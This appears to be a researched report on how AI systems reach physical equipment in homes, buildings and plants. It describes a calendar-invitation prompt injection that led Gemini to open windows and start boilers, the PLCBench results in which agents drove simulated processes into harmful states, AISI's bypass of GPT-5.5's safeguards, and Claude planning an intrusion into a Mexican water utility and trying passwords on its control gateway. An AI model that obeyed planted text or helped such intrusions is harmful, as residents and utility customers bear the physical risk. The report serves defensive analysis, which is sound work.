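Google tells users that home controls are for convenience and that they should not rely on Gemini where a device that fails to start or stop could hurt someone. But a smart plug can power a lamp or an electric heater, and Google's software may not detect which. Gemini's permission also covers devices that the owner adds later. Someone who connected two lamps in 2025 may buy a motorised window opener in 2026 without thinking about whether Gemini should control it.

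### A calendar invitation that opened windows

When Google added home controls to Gemini in 2024, Willison asked whether the company had considered prompt injection, in which an AI system reads text someone has planted and follows it as an instruction. By February 2025, researchers had used this method to operate equipment in a home (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025, *Invitation Is All You Need!*).

Gemini used a main model to talk to the user and separate agents for the calendar, email, home devices and other services. The researchers sent a calendar invitation with instructions planted in its title. When the user asked about upcoming events, the calendar agent passed the title to the main model, which treated the instructions as a request. When the user then thanked Gemini, it turned on a boiler, switched on the lights or opened the windows.

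Google had tried to prevent this kind of attack by not letting one agent start another. The rule didn't help, because the calendar agent only had to report the title, with its planted text, to the main model, which was allowed to start the home agent.

Nassi and colleagues used only their own accounts and homes. An attacker would need the victim's email address, and the victim's calendar would have to accept the invitation. Google lets people refuse invitations from unknown senders, but the researchers think most users keep the more open default. The attack worked through the phone app, so the victim could be away from home, and a boiler might run for hours before anyone noticed.

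The paper covers 14 threats, including data theft, unwanted video calls and offensive messages. The researchers rated the risk of each by combining the worst harm it could do with its likelihood. They calculated likelihood by averaging six scores from 0 to 3 for factors such as expertise, equipment and preparation time. They rated 73% of the threats as high to critical risk, but the text lists only ten of the 14 at that level, which is 71%. They may have counted the video call twice, since they started it through both an invitation and an email, which would make it 11 of 15, or 73%.

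That percentage overstates the physical danger. Almost all the attacks got the top likelihood rating, so even moderate harm was enough to make a risk "high", including the risk from turning on the lights. The researchers rated only one attack on home equipment critical, which was opening the windows, because someone might photograph the resident. They rated the danger of burglary one level lower.

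The researchers reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025. By late June, Google had added more requests for confirmation before sensitive actions, stricter handling of web links, and classifiers that look for planted instructions. Google called the techniques "theoretical" in its statement, although the researchers had recorded the attacks on video.

Nassi and colleagues rescored the attacks and estimate that a set of defences they recommend, some of which resemble Google's, would reduce every threat to medium risk or below. The estimate depends on the assumption that an attacker would need months to prepare. With the defences, the average likelihood score is 1.17, just under the 1.2 cutoff for "unlikely". If preparation took less than a month, the score would be 1.33 and the window attack would return to "high" risk. AI tools that help attackers write and test planted text could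 plausibly save that much time.

Google's restriction on locks also protects less than it appears to, because a burglar can enter a ground-floor flat through an open window as easily as through an unlocked door. A rule based on consequences, such as requiring confirmation for anything that opens the home from outside, would cover windows and doors, as well as devices connected later.

The attack can turn on boilers, but it is poorly suited to disrupting a power grid. Suppose an attacker reached 750,000 homes with 4 kW water heaters, enough to add 3 GW of demand if the heaters all came on together. Each heater would come on only after its owner talked to Gemini. If those conversations were spread evenly over 12 hours, demand would rise by about 2 MW in any 30 seconds, too little to have much effect on a large grid.

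### One robot vacuum, then 7,000

In February 2026, software engineer Sammy Azdoufal wanted to steer his DJI Romo robot vacuum with a PlayStation controller. He used an AI coding assistant to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers, and extracted the security token that proved he owned it. But the servers treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries (Lichtenberg, 2026).

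Azdoufal could use strangers' robot vacuums to watch live video, listen through the microphones and see floor plans of their homes, according to Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums*. According to a social media post quoted in the article, the number was over 10,000 and the robots' movements could also be controlled. Azdoufal didn't exploit the access. He told The Verge, which contacted DJI.

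DJI says it had found the flaw in an internal review in late January. It released fixes on 8 and 10 February, which the vacuums' owners didn't need to install. DroneXL's *Sammy Hacked 7,000 ROMO Vacuums. DJI Paid Him* (2026) reports that DJI fixed a separate flaw, which had let people get around a security PIN, by late February. DJI also paid $30,000 to a researcher it didn't name, and Azdoufal showed The Verge the payment email.

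The AI tool probably saved Azdoufal time, but DJI's servers caused the problem by failing to check which vacuum his token belonged to. Subaru's staff website similarly let one account open every connected car in three countries. In the DJI case, though, nobody was looking for a security flaw. An AI agent asked to make a game controller work could gain access to thousands of homes while doing exactly what its user wanted, and the user might not notice.

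The vacuums' cameras and microphones were far more dangerous than their ability to move. A vacuum can roll around a floor and perhaps trip someone, but the physical effects of 7,000 vacuums don't combine into a larger one, as those of water heaters on one grid do.

### The office building that rejected its own backups

An intruder can do more damage in an office building, where hundreds of small controllers may run the lights, shutters and heating. In 2021, attackers locked a German engineering firm out of an office building's automation system. The system used KNX, a European standard that lets switches and actuators exchange messages without a central controller.

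The attackers erased the devices' settings and locked them with a password that the firm didn't know. CISA explains in its advisory on the weakness that owners often can't reset such a password without entering the current one. The weakness affects devices that don't yet have a password, so owners who hadn't set one were most at risk of being locked out.

More than three-quarters of the building's several hundred devices stopped working, according to *House of Br1cks*, a presentation by Eberstaller, who helped to restore them. The firm still had the devices' programs, but couldn't load them without the password. Every vendor it asked considered the devices beyond repair and recommended replacing them, at a cost of more than $100,000.

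Dark Reading reports that the security firm Limes Security eventually recovered the password from the memory of one locked device, which let the engineering firm reprogram the system. By then, according to HSToday, people had been operating the building by hand for weeks. Nobody had demanded a ransom. A second European engineering firm later reported a very similar lockout.

Braham's water plant and the smaller Polish heat plant recovered from their lockouts by restoring backups. The German firm couldn't recover this way, though its devices were much less important. Building owners therefore need to know whether they have a backup and whether their devices will accept it after an attack.

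The same weakness matters to an owner who wants an AI agent to run a building. If the devices obey any message on the network, telling the agent to adjust only the lights doesn't stop it from sending other commands, either by mistake or because someone has planted instructions in a maintenance request. The owner needs a gateway that blocks those commands even when the agent sends them.

### Cooling that an AI system controls directly

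Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built limits of this kind into a system that cools data centres. Their first version, in 2016, only made recommendations. The operators learned from these but found them too much effort to carry out, so they asked whether they could get the savings without doing the work by hand. By August 2018, the AI system was controlling the cooling directly in several data centres (Gamble and Gao, 2018, *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*).

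The control process has four parts:

1. Every five minutes, software in the cloud collects readings from thousands of sensors.
2. Neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use. The software discards any that it is unsure about or that would break the operators' safety limits, and selects the most efficient of the rest.
3. The data centre's own control system checks the selected settings against a separate set of limits before applying them.
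4. If the AI system breaks a safety limit, the ordinary rule-based controls take over. Operators can also switch to them at any time, and a human command always overrides the AI.

Energy savings on cooling rose from 12% at launch to around 30% after nine months. These figures compare the energy used per unit of cooling with the data centres' own past performance. If cooling took a tenth of a data centre's power, a 30% saving would cut the total by 3%. Google gave up some further savings by restricting the system to a narrower range of settings than the equipment could handle.

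Tests in two ordinary buildings found smaller savings. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes trials run with the building controls firm Trane at a university and at a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The researchers alternated days between their AI system and Trane's existing controller so that both ran in similar weather. The AI system used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. Beating a well-designed controller in the same season is harder than beating past performance, so these figures are probably a better guide for most building owners.

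The AI system received 50 sensor readings and could change 12 settings, including which machines ran and how cold the water should be. At each step it considered 100,000 possible combinations. It kept a combination only if

μ + ασ ≤ u

μ is the predicted value of a quantity with an upper limit u, σ measures how much several neural networks disagree about that prediction, and α sets how cautious the system is. Suppose the cooling water must stay at or below 8°C, and the networks predict 7.4°C with a σ of 0.4°C. If α is 1, the cautious estimate is 7.8°C and the combination passes, but if α is 2, the estimate is 8.2°C and the system rejects it.

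This test depends on accurate predictions, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't guarantee temperatures would stay within limits. They allowed small violations. The system also sometimes chose a combination with less certain predictions, to learn from the result in a working building. The building's own control system checked every command and could change it before it reached the equipment.

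*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) finds that the AI system met the comfort limits about as often as Trane's controller, but notes that the evidence comes from two live experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout. Gamble and Gao's results also come from a company describing its own product.

Unlike a language-model agent, these cooling systems read numbers rather than text, so nobody can redirect them with a calendar invitation, although false sensor readings could still make them choose the wrong settings. They also can't look for a new tool or write a program. An owner who replaced one with a general-purpose agent would lose both protections, unless a separate controller still limited the settings.

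MIRI's *Takeover Not Required* predicts that people will hand over control because they benefit from it, and the history of Google's system gives this some support. The operators stopped carrying out each action themselves because it was a chore, and nobody had to pressure them. But they kept the old controls ready so they could take back control of the cooling without shutting down the data centre.

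### Advice and engineering agents in industrial plants

Industrial plants have used machine learning for years, mostly to predict faults. According to CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from nine agencies in seven countries, language models usually work further from the machinery, on business computers with data exported from the plant.

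The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for industrial equipment, because they can invent false information. They don't rule out AI control altogether. Their main recommendations are:

- Plants should limit AI control of equipment unless a person is involved in the decision.
- Plants should send data out to the AI system, without giving it a permanent connection back in.
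- Equipment should return to ordinary automation or manual operation if the AI system fails.
- Owners should be able to turn off AI features that a vendor has built into a product.
- Logs should record an AI system's actions under a separate identity, so that investigators can distinguish them from those of staff.

At the town water tank, an AI system set up according to this advice might receive a copy of the pump's readings and warn staff that the motor would fail within a month, but it couldn't stop the pump. A false warning might lead the town to replace a good motor, but it wouldn't make the tank overflow.

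The agencies also warn that staff may lose the skills to run equipment by hand. Manual operation limited the harm at several US water utilities, but a plant could have a fallback procedure that the staff on duty have never practised.

The guidance is voluntary, and some of it conflicts with what vendors want to sell. The agencies note that some industrial devices now come with AI features that may need an internet connection, and they expect more devices with AI features for engineering and changing controls. A device that needs the vendor's cloud service is hard to reconcile with the advice against permanent connections.

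Engineering agents, which are AI systems that write or change the programs in a plant's controllers, are the product most likely to test this advice. Siemens began selling an assistant that writes PLC code in 2024, and in May 2025 it announced agents meant to carry out whole engineering tasks. Rockwell Automation has added a similar assistant to its design software. In ordinary use, an engineer reviews the code and loads it into the PLC, so the agent doesn't command the pump directly.

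An agent in this position may still have more useful access than most intruders. The hackers who attacked US controllers from March 2026 had to copy project files to find out which values controlled the equipment. An engineering agent starts with such files open, so it can read details such as the name of a pump, an alarm level and the instructions that stop a tank from overflowing.

The protection therefore depends heavily on the engineer's review. If an agent changes 400 lines to improve a pump's energy use, and one of them raises the high-level alarm from 4.5 to 5.5 metres on a 5-metre tank, a tired reviewer could miss it. A simulation that overfills the tank would catch the mistake more reliably, as would a rule barring the agent from editing alarm settings.

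### Owners' permissions compared with intruders' reach

AI assistants can reach far more equipment in homes than any known intruder has controlled. Google's platform has more than 200 times as many devices as the roughly three million that Aisuru, Kimwolf and two other botnets had infected. Most of the infected devices could also do little physically, whereas Google's total includes thermostats, blinds and other equipment that people connected so they could control it.

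| Type of reach | Earlier figure | Later figure | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devices on Google's home platform | 600 million (2024) | 750 million (2025) | 25% in a year |
| Industrial hosts exposed to the internet | 129,000 (2024) | 134,000 (early 2026) | 4% in about two years |
| Largest botnets | 600,000 (Mirai, 2016) | 1 to 4 million (Aisuru, 2025) | About 6% to 23% a year |

The first row comes from Google, which has an interest in a large total, and it includes devices that Gemini could not yet control. Even so, the number of devices that owners allow AI systems to operate is almost certainly growing faster than the number of industrial controllers exposed to the internet. Botnets are closer in percentage growth, but Google's platform added 150 million devices in one year, far more than any botnet has.

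An intruder can also use the owner's permissions. The calendar attack worked only because someone had connected the boiler and windows to Gemini, and Azdoufal's token worked because thousands of people had connected their vacuums to DJI. Each device added to a platform is therefore another one that the assistant, and anyone who can mislead it, can operate.

There isn't enough evidence to make a comparison for plants, because an AI system permitted to change a set point usually works inside a private network that internet scans miss. Siemens, Rockwell and their competitors could provide much of the missing data by publishing how many plants let these companies' AI tools load changes into a controller without an engineer's approval.

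## AI agents tested on and used against industrial controllers

Owners who let an AI system run their cooling tell it which settings it may change, but an intruder's AI agent has to find out for itself which settings to change. PLCBench (Zhou and colleagues, August 2026) measures how well agents can do this. In 75 of 240 runs (31.3%), the agents drove a simulated process into a harmful state and kept it there for 30 seconds.

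### Real controllers, simulated processes

The test used four real PLCs, from Siemens, Schneider Electric, Beckhoff and Mitsubishi. A separate computer simulated the equipment. It sent sensor readings to the PLC, received the PLC's commands, calculated how the process would respond and sent the next readings. The four processes were a single tank, a heating process, a mixing process in which both level and temperature mattered, and a group of four linked tanks. Five models (DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT 5.5, Kimi K2.7 and Sonnet 5) tried each of the 16 combinations of PLC and process three times.

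Each agent received the PLC's network address, a description of the process, the harmful state to aim for and a live view of some process readings. It could write and run its own programs, using public software for industrial protocols. The researchers didn't tell it which protocol the PLC used, what the PLC's program did or which memory locations mattered. It had an hour and 100 actions to reach the harmful state.

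PLCBench's rules didn't allow agents to manage the controller itself, for example by stopping it or replacing its program. Many of the attackers in Poland and at US water utilities did something of this kind. The benchmark tests whether agents can steer a process while its controller keeps running. This is probably harder than causing a simple outage, so the results are poor evidence of how easily an agent could cause one.

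### Where the runs stopped

| Furthest point reached | Runs |
|---|---|
| Never found the PLC's service | 49 |
| Found the service, but got no valid reading | 49 |
| Got a reading, but made no process-linked write | 5 |
| Made a process-linked write, but disturbed the process for less than 5 seconds | 22 |
| Disturbed the process for 5 seconds, but didn't hold the target state for 30 | 40 |
| Held the target state for 30 seconds | 75 |

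Almost all of the 98 early failures happened on the Beckhoff and Mitsubishi PLCs, where agents got valid readings in only 24 of 120 runs, compared with 118 of 120 on the Siemens and Schneider PLCs. Agents always found the Beckhoff's service but rarely got data from it. They rarely found the Mitsubishi's service, but got data every time they did. The researchers had checked beforehand that both PLCs worked, and that a script with inside knowledge could reach every target.

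To see how much the unfamiliar protocols mattered, Zhou and colleagues ran all four processes on a software PLC that used Modbus. Agents made a process-linked write in all 60 runs and reached the target in 30. Once they had made such a write, agents reached the target about as often on the software PLC (50%) as on the real ones (55%), so the easier protocol helped them make the write but not reach the target afterward. Because Modbus is widespread, many exposed devices may be closer to this easy case than to the Beckhoff.

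Agents that could read the PLC managed a process-linked write in 137 of 142 runs, mostly by trial and error, although this step was expected to be the hard part for an outsider because a PLC's memory has no labels. They succeeded partly because the researchers had deliberately made these PLCs writable and loaded them with small programs for a single process. An agent may also sometimes have hit a relevant value by luck, since runs were scored only on where the agent wrote, not on whether it understood what it was doing. A large plant's controllers can hold thousands of values, and some wrong guesses would set off alarms.

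The 31.3% success rate averages one strong model and four much weaker ones. GPT 5.5 reached the target in 38 of its 48 runs (79%), while the other four models reached it in 5 to 15 runs each (19% of their combined runs). GPT 5.5 got readings in 40 runs and made a process-linked write in all 40, but two of those runs still failed. It was the only model to succeed at least once with every combination of PLC and process, though it succeeded in all three runs for only nine of the 16 combinations.

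An attacker can choose the best model available, so 79% is the more relevant figure. It is probably out of date, because OpenAI has released several newer models since GPT 5.5. Zhou and colleagues counted refusals as failures, so some of the lower scores may partly reflect unwillingness.

### Why better feedback helped

In a further experiment, the researchers gave agents a fuller view of the process, including intermediate measurements, the state of the control loop and summaries of recent changes. The experiment used only the Siemens and Schneider PLCs, which were easy to get into, and left out the single tank. The researchers compared 90 runs with 90 earlier ones that used the same models, PLCs and processes.

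The number of runs that reached the target rose from 38 of the 86 with a process-linked write (44.2%) to 57 of 89 (64.0%).

The likely reason is that a working controller counteracts the agent's changes. If an agent changes a value to overheat the process and the temperature hardly moves, it may have changed the wrong value, the process may be slow, or the controller may have turned down the heater to compensate. An agent that sees only the temperature can't distinguish these cases. If it can also see the heater's power falling, it can infer that it has to deal with the controller.

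The results fit this explanation, because the extra information helped more with holding a harmful state than with starting one. The share of process-linked writes that led to a 5-second disturbance rose from 80% to 88%, and the share of those disturbances that became lasting rose from 55% to 73%.

Even in the ordinary runs, a separate status tool gave agents some labelled readings. An intruder who finds a bare PLC on the internet wouldn't have these, and would have to work out from unlabelled memory which number is the water level. An intruder who reaches an operator screen would have a view more like the fuller one. Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend that access to detailed readings shouldn't automatically include permission to change anything. For example, a town could give its contractor a connection that shows every reading from the pump but accepts no commands.

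### How much harm the agents did

In the single-tank process, the agents' target was to keep the water level above 85% for just half a minute. In the town's five-metre tank, that threshold would be 4.25 metres, a little above the level at which the pump normally stops but well below the rim, so reaching it would not cause a flood.

The researchers chose targets that the PLCs' protective logic didn't fully cover. In the single tank, that logic activated at 90%. In the heating process, the target began at 130°C and the cut-out at 135°C. In the mixing process, the target was a high level combined with a high temperature, and the logic that responded to a high level didn't adjust the heater. This is a weakness in the programs, since a vessel that is both full and hot can be dangerous even if neither condition is dangerous alone. But Zhou and colleagues didn't examine whether any of these states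 would damage equipment.

In PLCBench, all the protection was inside the PLC that the agent was attacking. There was no separate safety system, such as a float switch, and no operator who could notice an odd reading and turn a hand switch. PLCBench therefore covers only part of the fifth step from connection to consequence, which is whether the effect lasts. It tests whether an agent can overcome the controller, but not whether it can also overcome these other safeguards.

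Agents can also do more damage than anyone intended. In a test by Forescout, which sells security products for industrial equipment, a model adapted an existing exploit (a program that takes advantage of a flaw) for use on a controller. A later attempt ruined the device. An attacker who only wanted to look around a plant could cause an outage in the same way.

### Getting through the office network

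PLCBench agents started at the controller, but most controllers sit behind a company's ordinary network. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the whole attack, from that network to the industrial control system, in a seven-step cyber range, or simulated network, called Cooling Tower. According to AISI's March 2026 paper on its ranges, the best models at the time completed an average of 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps.

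In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview also failed to finish the Cooling Tower range. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* explains that it got stuck in the office part of the network, so the result revealed little about its skill with industrial equipment. GPT-5.5 had trouble in the same place, The Decoder reported. By May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the whole range in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* It was the first model to do so. With only ten attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. AISI doesn't appear to have published a Cooling Tower result for any later model.

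GPT-5.5 is the most informative case because it was tested on both Cooling Tower and PLCBench. It couldn't get through the office network in Cooling Tower, but it was easily the best model on PLCBench, which had no office network. Ordinary computers seem to have been a bigger obstacle for GPT-5.5 in the first half of 2026 than the industrial controllers behind them.

Newer models have since become much better at attacking ordinary computers. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced results from a harder range with stronger security and no planted way in. Zero Energy doesn't seem to include industrial equipment, despite its name. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes it as the IT network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research.

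Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, and a set-up error gave them more access to internal systems at the start than planned, though no passwords. The models in Zero Energy faced automated defences, but no security staff were watching. Comparing those 15 hours with the six months that intruders spent inside Ukrainian electricity companies in 2015 would be misleading, because the intruders had to avoid being noticed by staff.

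Still, a model that can do this would probably have less trouble with the office part of Cooling Tower. AISI also tracks how long a human expert would need for the security tasks that models can complete. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months, or grew 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth a year, and both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. Nobody seems to have measured a similar trend for attacks on industrial controllers.

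### The Monterrey water utility

The best-documented real case began in January 2026, when an unknown attacker broke into the office network of the water and drainage utility that serves Monterrey, Mexico. The break-in was part of a campaign against several Mexican government organisations. The security firm Gambit recovered a large collection of the attacker's files, and Dragos analysed more than 350 of them, most of which were malicious programs written by AI.

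According to Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, Anthropic's Claude planned the intrusion and wrote and improved the attacker's tools, while OpenAI's GPT models processed the stolen information. Claude wrote one 17,000-line program and revised it as parts failed. It also turned a basic tool for controlling compromised machines into a polished one in two days.

The attacker, who had shown no earlier interest in industrial equipment, asked Claude to explore the office network. Claude found a server that connected the office network to the utility's control systems and identified it as a possible route to the equipment. It then researched the product and tried a long list of likely passwords on the server's log-in page, but none worked. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker got into the control systems.

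The attacker couldn't get past an ordinary password and never sent a command to any equipment. But Claude had turned a data theft into an attempt on a water utility's controls. Many criminals who break into office networks never notice the industrial equipment behind them, or wouldn't know what to do with it. If their AI tools point it out, a larger share of office break-ins will lead to attempts on controllers.

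Dragos concludes that AI makes industrial equipment more visible to intruders and saves them time, but it found no new kind of attack on such equipment. It also argues that preventive measures such as firewalls and passwords are no longer enough and that owners need to monitor their control networks. This advice is sound, because a long series of failed log-ins is easy to notice if someone is looking, although Dragos sells that kind of monitoring and a password was enough to keep the intruder out in this case.

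### AI-written programs for Siemens controllers

The broadest official warning is *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (AA26-231A), a 2026 advisory from five US agencies: NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA. The advisory describes attackers who use AI to write programs that can read and change values in Siemens PLCs. The attackers disguise these programs as ordinary monitoring tools. They look for PLCs that are exposed to the internet or poorly separated from other networks, and that have known flaws or weak passwords. The PLC models they target include some safety controllers.

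The agencies think the attackers are mostly gathering information, testing their methods and preparing to cause disruption later. They don't name the attackers, give a number of victims or describe any physical effect. The warning came shortly after the July wave of attacks on US water utilities (Greig, 2026, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools*).

The agencies write that AI has been "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to develop such tools, but they give no measurements. The attackers built on public software that already let programmers communicate with these PLCs, so a competent programmer could have written a similar tool before language models existed. The reduction matters more for people who lack that skill and for anyone who wants versions for many models of PLC.

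Brian Proctor, who runs Frenos, a company that tests the security of industrial systems, told Greig that "the barrier that used to be expertise is now time" and that causing an effect is easy once the reconnaissance is done. Proctor's company benefits from that message, but PLCBench gives it some support. GPT 5.5 reached its target in 95% of the runs in which it made a process-linked write. For the other four models the figure was 38%, so this step was not easy for them, and none of the agents had to deal with a plant's staff.

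### Which of the six steps AI makes cheaper

An attacker first needs a connection to the equipment, and AI doesn't help with that. An agent can't reach a pump that runs from a float switch and a relay, however capable the agent is.

How much AI helps with the second step, reaching the device from outside, depends on the route. Exposed PLCs were already easy to find because scanning companies keep searchable indexes of them. Getting in through an office network used to take skilled people a long time, and AI saves the most work there. One-way gateways are as effective against AI agents as against people.

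At the third step, getting the device to accept a command, AI helps more with unfamiliar protocols than with passwords. On the two difficult PLCs, GPT 5.5 got readings in 16 of 24 runs, while the other four models together got them in 8 of 96. Zhou and colleagues conclude that owners shouldn't rely on unfamiliar protocols for protection, because agents can work them out. In Monterrey, Claude couldn't guess the password, and a better model might not have guessed it either.

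AI probably reduces the need for specialist knowledge most at the fourth step, the process-linked write. Stuxnet's makers had to learn how their target worked before attacking it, whereas agents in PLCBench learned enough during the attack, usually within about 20 actions.

AI helps only partly with the fifth step. A capable agent can keep a process in a bad state despite the controller's corrections, at least briefly and in a simulation. It can't stop a worker from turning a hand switch or reprogram a relief valve that has no computer. It might delay the worker by showing false readings, as human attackers have done, but PLCBench didn't test that.

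The sixth step, an effect beyond the site, depends mostly on the physical system, such as whether towns share water pipes. But AI makes it cheaper to attack many sites. If breaking into a utility's office network cost as much as breaking into Zero Energy, 1,000 successful break-ins would cost about $168,000 in computing. An agent could also attack sites with different set-ups, working out each one as it went, whereas the attackers in July 2026 probably relied on similar set-ups.

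The steps that AI doesn't make easier limit how much it can help an attacker. As a rough illustration, suppose each of the six steps succeeds 80% of the time, so the whole chain succeeds about 26% of the time. If AI raises the odds to 95% at only the second, third and fourth steps, the chain succeeds about 44% of the time (0.95³ × 0.8³). Even if those three steps never failed, the figure would be only 51%. An owner who adds a float switch or practises manual operation strengthens defences at the steps where AI helps attackers least.

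### Safeguards in the models

AI companies try to stop their models from helping with attacks. The Monterrey attacker used commercial models from two of the largest companies, so their safeguards didn't prevent that intrusion. AISI took six hours to develop a method that bypassed GPT-5.5's safeguards for every harmful request in its test. The Decoder reports that OpenAI then made several changes, but AISI couldn't check how well the final version worked.

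OpenAI has since launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter limits on riskier security work. Thesis9 reports that a more permissive version is available only to approved security users, and that OpenAI still monitors how they use it. These restrictions could make misuse harder, but they also mean a small water utility may have to apply for the kind of help most useful to it.

These limits don't apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download, run privately and modify. AISI found that such models were 6 to 10 months behind the best ones on security tasks in 2025, and that the gap had since narrowed. AISI cautioned that open-weight models might not match the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. In PLCBench, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.7, which come from Chinese companies that release their models' weights, reached the target in 14 of 96 runs. If open-weight models are less than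 a year behind, they could match GPT-5.5's result by the middle of 2027.

### AI for defenders

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws before attackers do. AISI notes that security teams have reported large advances in this, and *When AI Leaves the Lab* reports that the UK government is exploring the use of frontier models to defend public bodies. That work isn't specific to industrial equipment.

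Finding flaws faster helps a plant less than it helps an office, because controllers take much longer to update than office computers. If AI finds flaws in PLCs faster than owners can install the fixes, the number of known but unpatched flaws will grow, and attackers will be able to read about them.

AI could be more useful for monitoring control networks, which are more predictable than office networks because the same machines exchange the same kinds of messages every day. The five agencies advise owners to look for connections at unusual hours, commands from computers that engineers don't normally use, and changes with no matching work order. An AI system could compare these signs with maintenance records and flag the ones that warrant a site visit. It would need only a copy of the data, so an intruder who misled it couldn't use it to operate the pump.

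Zhou and colleagues also suggest checking each command against the state of the process before the PLC accepts it. On the town's tank, a gateway could refuse any upper set point above 4.5 metres, whether it came from an engineer, a criminal or an AI agent. Even a skilled agent couldn't get around the limit without changing the gateway too. They haven't tested this defence, but PLCBench could be used to test it by running the same agents against the same controllers with and without the check.
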